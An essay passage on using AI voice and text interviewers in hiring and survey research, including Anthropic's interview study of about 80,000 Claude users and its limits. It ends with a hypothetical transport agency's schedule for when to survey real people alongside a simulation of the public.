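The best evidence on quality comes from hiring. *Voice AI in Firms* (Henkel, 2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then assessed the interviews and decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer. They were also more likely to start the job and stay in it, and those hired were no less productive. The AI interviews were more consistent and seem to have collected more useful information.

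Unlike people taking an opinion survey, job applicants have a strong reason to finish an interview and answer carefully. The studies of research interviews that Rothschild and colleagues review are smaller, and their results are more mixed. In a randomized experiment with 1,200 participants, follow-up questions from an AI led people to give more specific and detailed answers. In another study of 399 participants, AI interviewers made interviews less burdensome but did worse than human interviewers on sensitive questions and complicated situations.

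A third study suggests that AI interviewers may suit very sensitive topics on which people tend to give socially acceptable answers. These findings could both be right, since someone may find it easier to admit heavy drinking to an AI, while a human interviewer may be better at noticing distress and knowing what to ask next. A researcher might therefore use an AI interviewer to find out only how much someone drinks, but a human to understand why.

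Rothschild and colleagues consider the risk low when the AI only switches between text and speech, moderate when it translates or rephrases questions, and high when it can write new ones. The more freely the AI adapts the questions, the less certain researchers can be that two people answered the same one. A sensible compromise is to ask everyone the main questions in fixed words and let the AI improvise only afterwards. The ICC/ESOMAR code requires researchers to tell people at the start if a synthetic persona is interviewing them.

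Anthropic first tested its AI interviewing tool, Anthropic Interviewer, on 1,250 professionals, including 1,000 from the general workforce and 125 scientists. In December 2025 it invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part within a week, in 70 languages. The AI asked everyone the same set of questions and adapted its follow-ups to their answers. Claude then categorized the answers and picked out quotations, and people reviewed those selected for publication.

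The follow-up questions produced information that a short questionnaire might have missed. Many people first said they wanted AI to make them more productive. When the interviewer asked what that would make possible, some said they really wanted more time with their families. But asking about deeper hopes also encourages people to give more admirable answers. Anthropic could measure this effect by asking a random half of participants a more neutral follow-up.

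The participants aren't representative of the public, since they all had Claude accounts and chose to be interviewed. A random sample of 80,508 people would have a margin of error of about 0.3 points, but that figure would mean very little here. 81% said AI had taken a step toward what they hoped for, but people who had tried AI and given up on it were less likely to be asked. In separate research on Americans' views, Anthropic reports that only 15% trust AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

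The interviews are much better evidence of what some Claude users hope for than of how common those hopes are. They also weren't independent, because Anthropic's own model, Claude, asked the company's customers about AI and then classified their answers. The percentages therefore depend partly on Claude's judgment, even though the answers came from people. If two people independently classified a few hundred randomly chosen transcripts, Anthropic could see how often they agreed with Claude and with each other.

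AI interviewers reduce the cost of interviewing, but they don't make people more willing to respond. They can also make contamination harder to notice. If someone sends an AI agent to answer an AI interviewer, the result could be a fluent transcript of a conversation in which no person took part. AI interviewers are therefore safest to use with people recruited by post or from another reliable list. A survey organization could use the money it saves on interviewers to find people who usually don't respond.

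### A schedule for one organization

A hypothetical transport agency serves two million adults. It has a simulation of the public and wants to know when it still needs to ask real people. The answer depends mainly on how serious a mistake would be and how soon the agency would discover it.

The table assumes that a completed answer costs $50 from a random sample of addresses, $5 from an opt-in panel, $30 in a short interview about a leaflet, and $100 from a disabled passenger. It also assumes that, because of weighting, 1,500 answers from a postal survey or a survey of disabled passengers are only as informative as 1,000 from a simple random sample.

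| Decision | Use of the simulation | New human answers | How often | Average cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of a leaflet | Find confusing passages before people see it | 30 short interviews | Each new leaflet, about six a year | $5,400 |
| Choice of advertising slogans | Rank 20 ideas | 1,400 people from an opt-in panel | Twice a year | $14,000 |
| Whether passengers' satisfaction is changing | Label estimates between surveys as forecasts | 1,640 people from random addresses | Every year | $82,000 |
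| Services for disabled passengers | Test draft questions only | 400 disabled passengers | Every two years | $20,000 |
| A large fare increase or the closure of routes | Test draft questions only | 1,640 people from random addresses | Before each decision, about every two years | $41,000 |
| Response to a strike or serious accident | Provide a first guess for internal use | 820 people from random addresses | Within a month, about once a year | $41,000 |

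The total is about $203,000 a year, and four-fifths of it pays for random samples. Thirty interviews are enough for a leaflet because a problem that affects one reader in ten has a 96% chance of coming up at least once. For the slogans, the agency tests the five the simulation ranked highest and two chosen at random from the other 15, each with 200 people. If the randomly chosen slogans often do as well as the top five, the ranking isn't very useful. Testing all 20 would cost $26,000 a year more.

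An opt-in panel is good enough for slogans because the agency only compares them with each other and can easily replace a bad one. With 200 people per slogan, the agency can reliably detect only differences of about 14 percentage points or more. The fare survey needs a better sample because the agency wants to know what share of the public would object, and a mistake could leave people without a way to get to work. The fare survey's margin of error would be about three percentage points.

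Disabled passengers need a survey of their own because a sample of 1,640 adults may contain too few of them to analyze separately. The agency can draw names at random from its list of people with disabled travel passes, although this misses those who have never applied for one. Rothschild and colleagues suspect that simulations are least accurate for the people who are most expensive to reach, so simulating disabled passengers' answers would be a poor way to save money.

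The agency can set the interval between satisfaction surveys by dividing the largest error it can accept by the fastest change in satisfaction it has seen. If it can accept an error of six points and satisfaction has never changed by more than five points a year, it should run a survey at least every 14 months or so, and once a year is enough. If satisfaction once fell by 12 points in a year, the agency should run one every six months. An agency with no earlier surveys can't make this calculation and should start with two a year.

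Surveying every year instead of every quarter would save $246,000, far more than the simulation saves on slogans, but the agency could survey less often without a simulation. The yearly survey can also include ten questions whose results stay sealed until the simulation has predicted them. With 1,640 people, the agency would usually notice a six-point error on any of these questions, and could then stop using the simulation for that subject.

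Managers are most likely to skip the survey after a strike or accident, because they will be busy and will already have a number from the simulation. That is also when opinion is most likely to have changed since the last human data were collected. The agency should reserve the $41,000 at the start of the year and prepare the letters and core questions in advance, so that nobody has to argue for the survey during a crisis.
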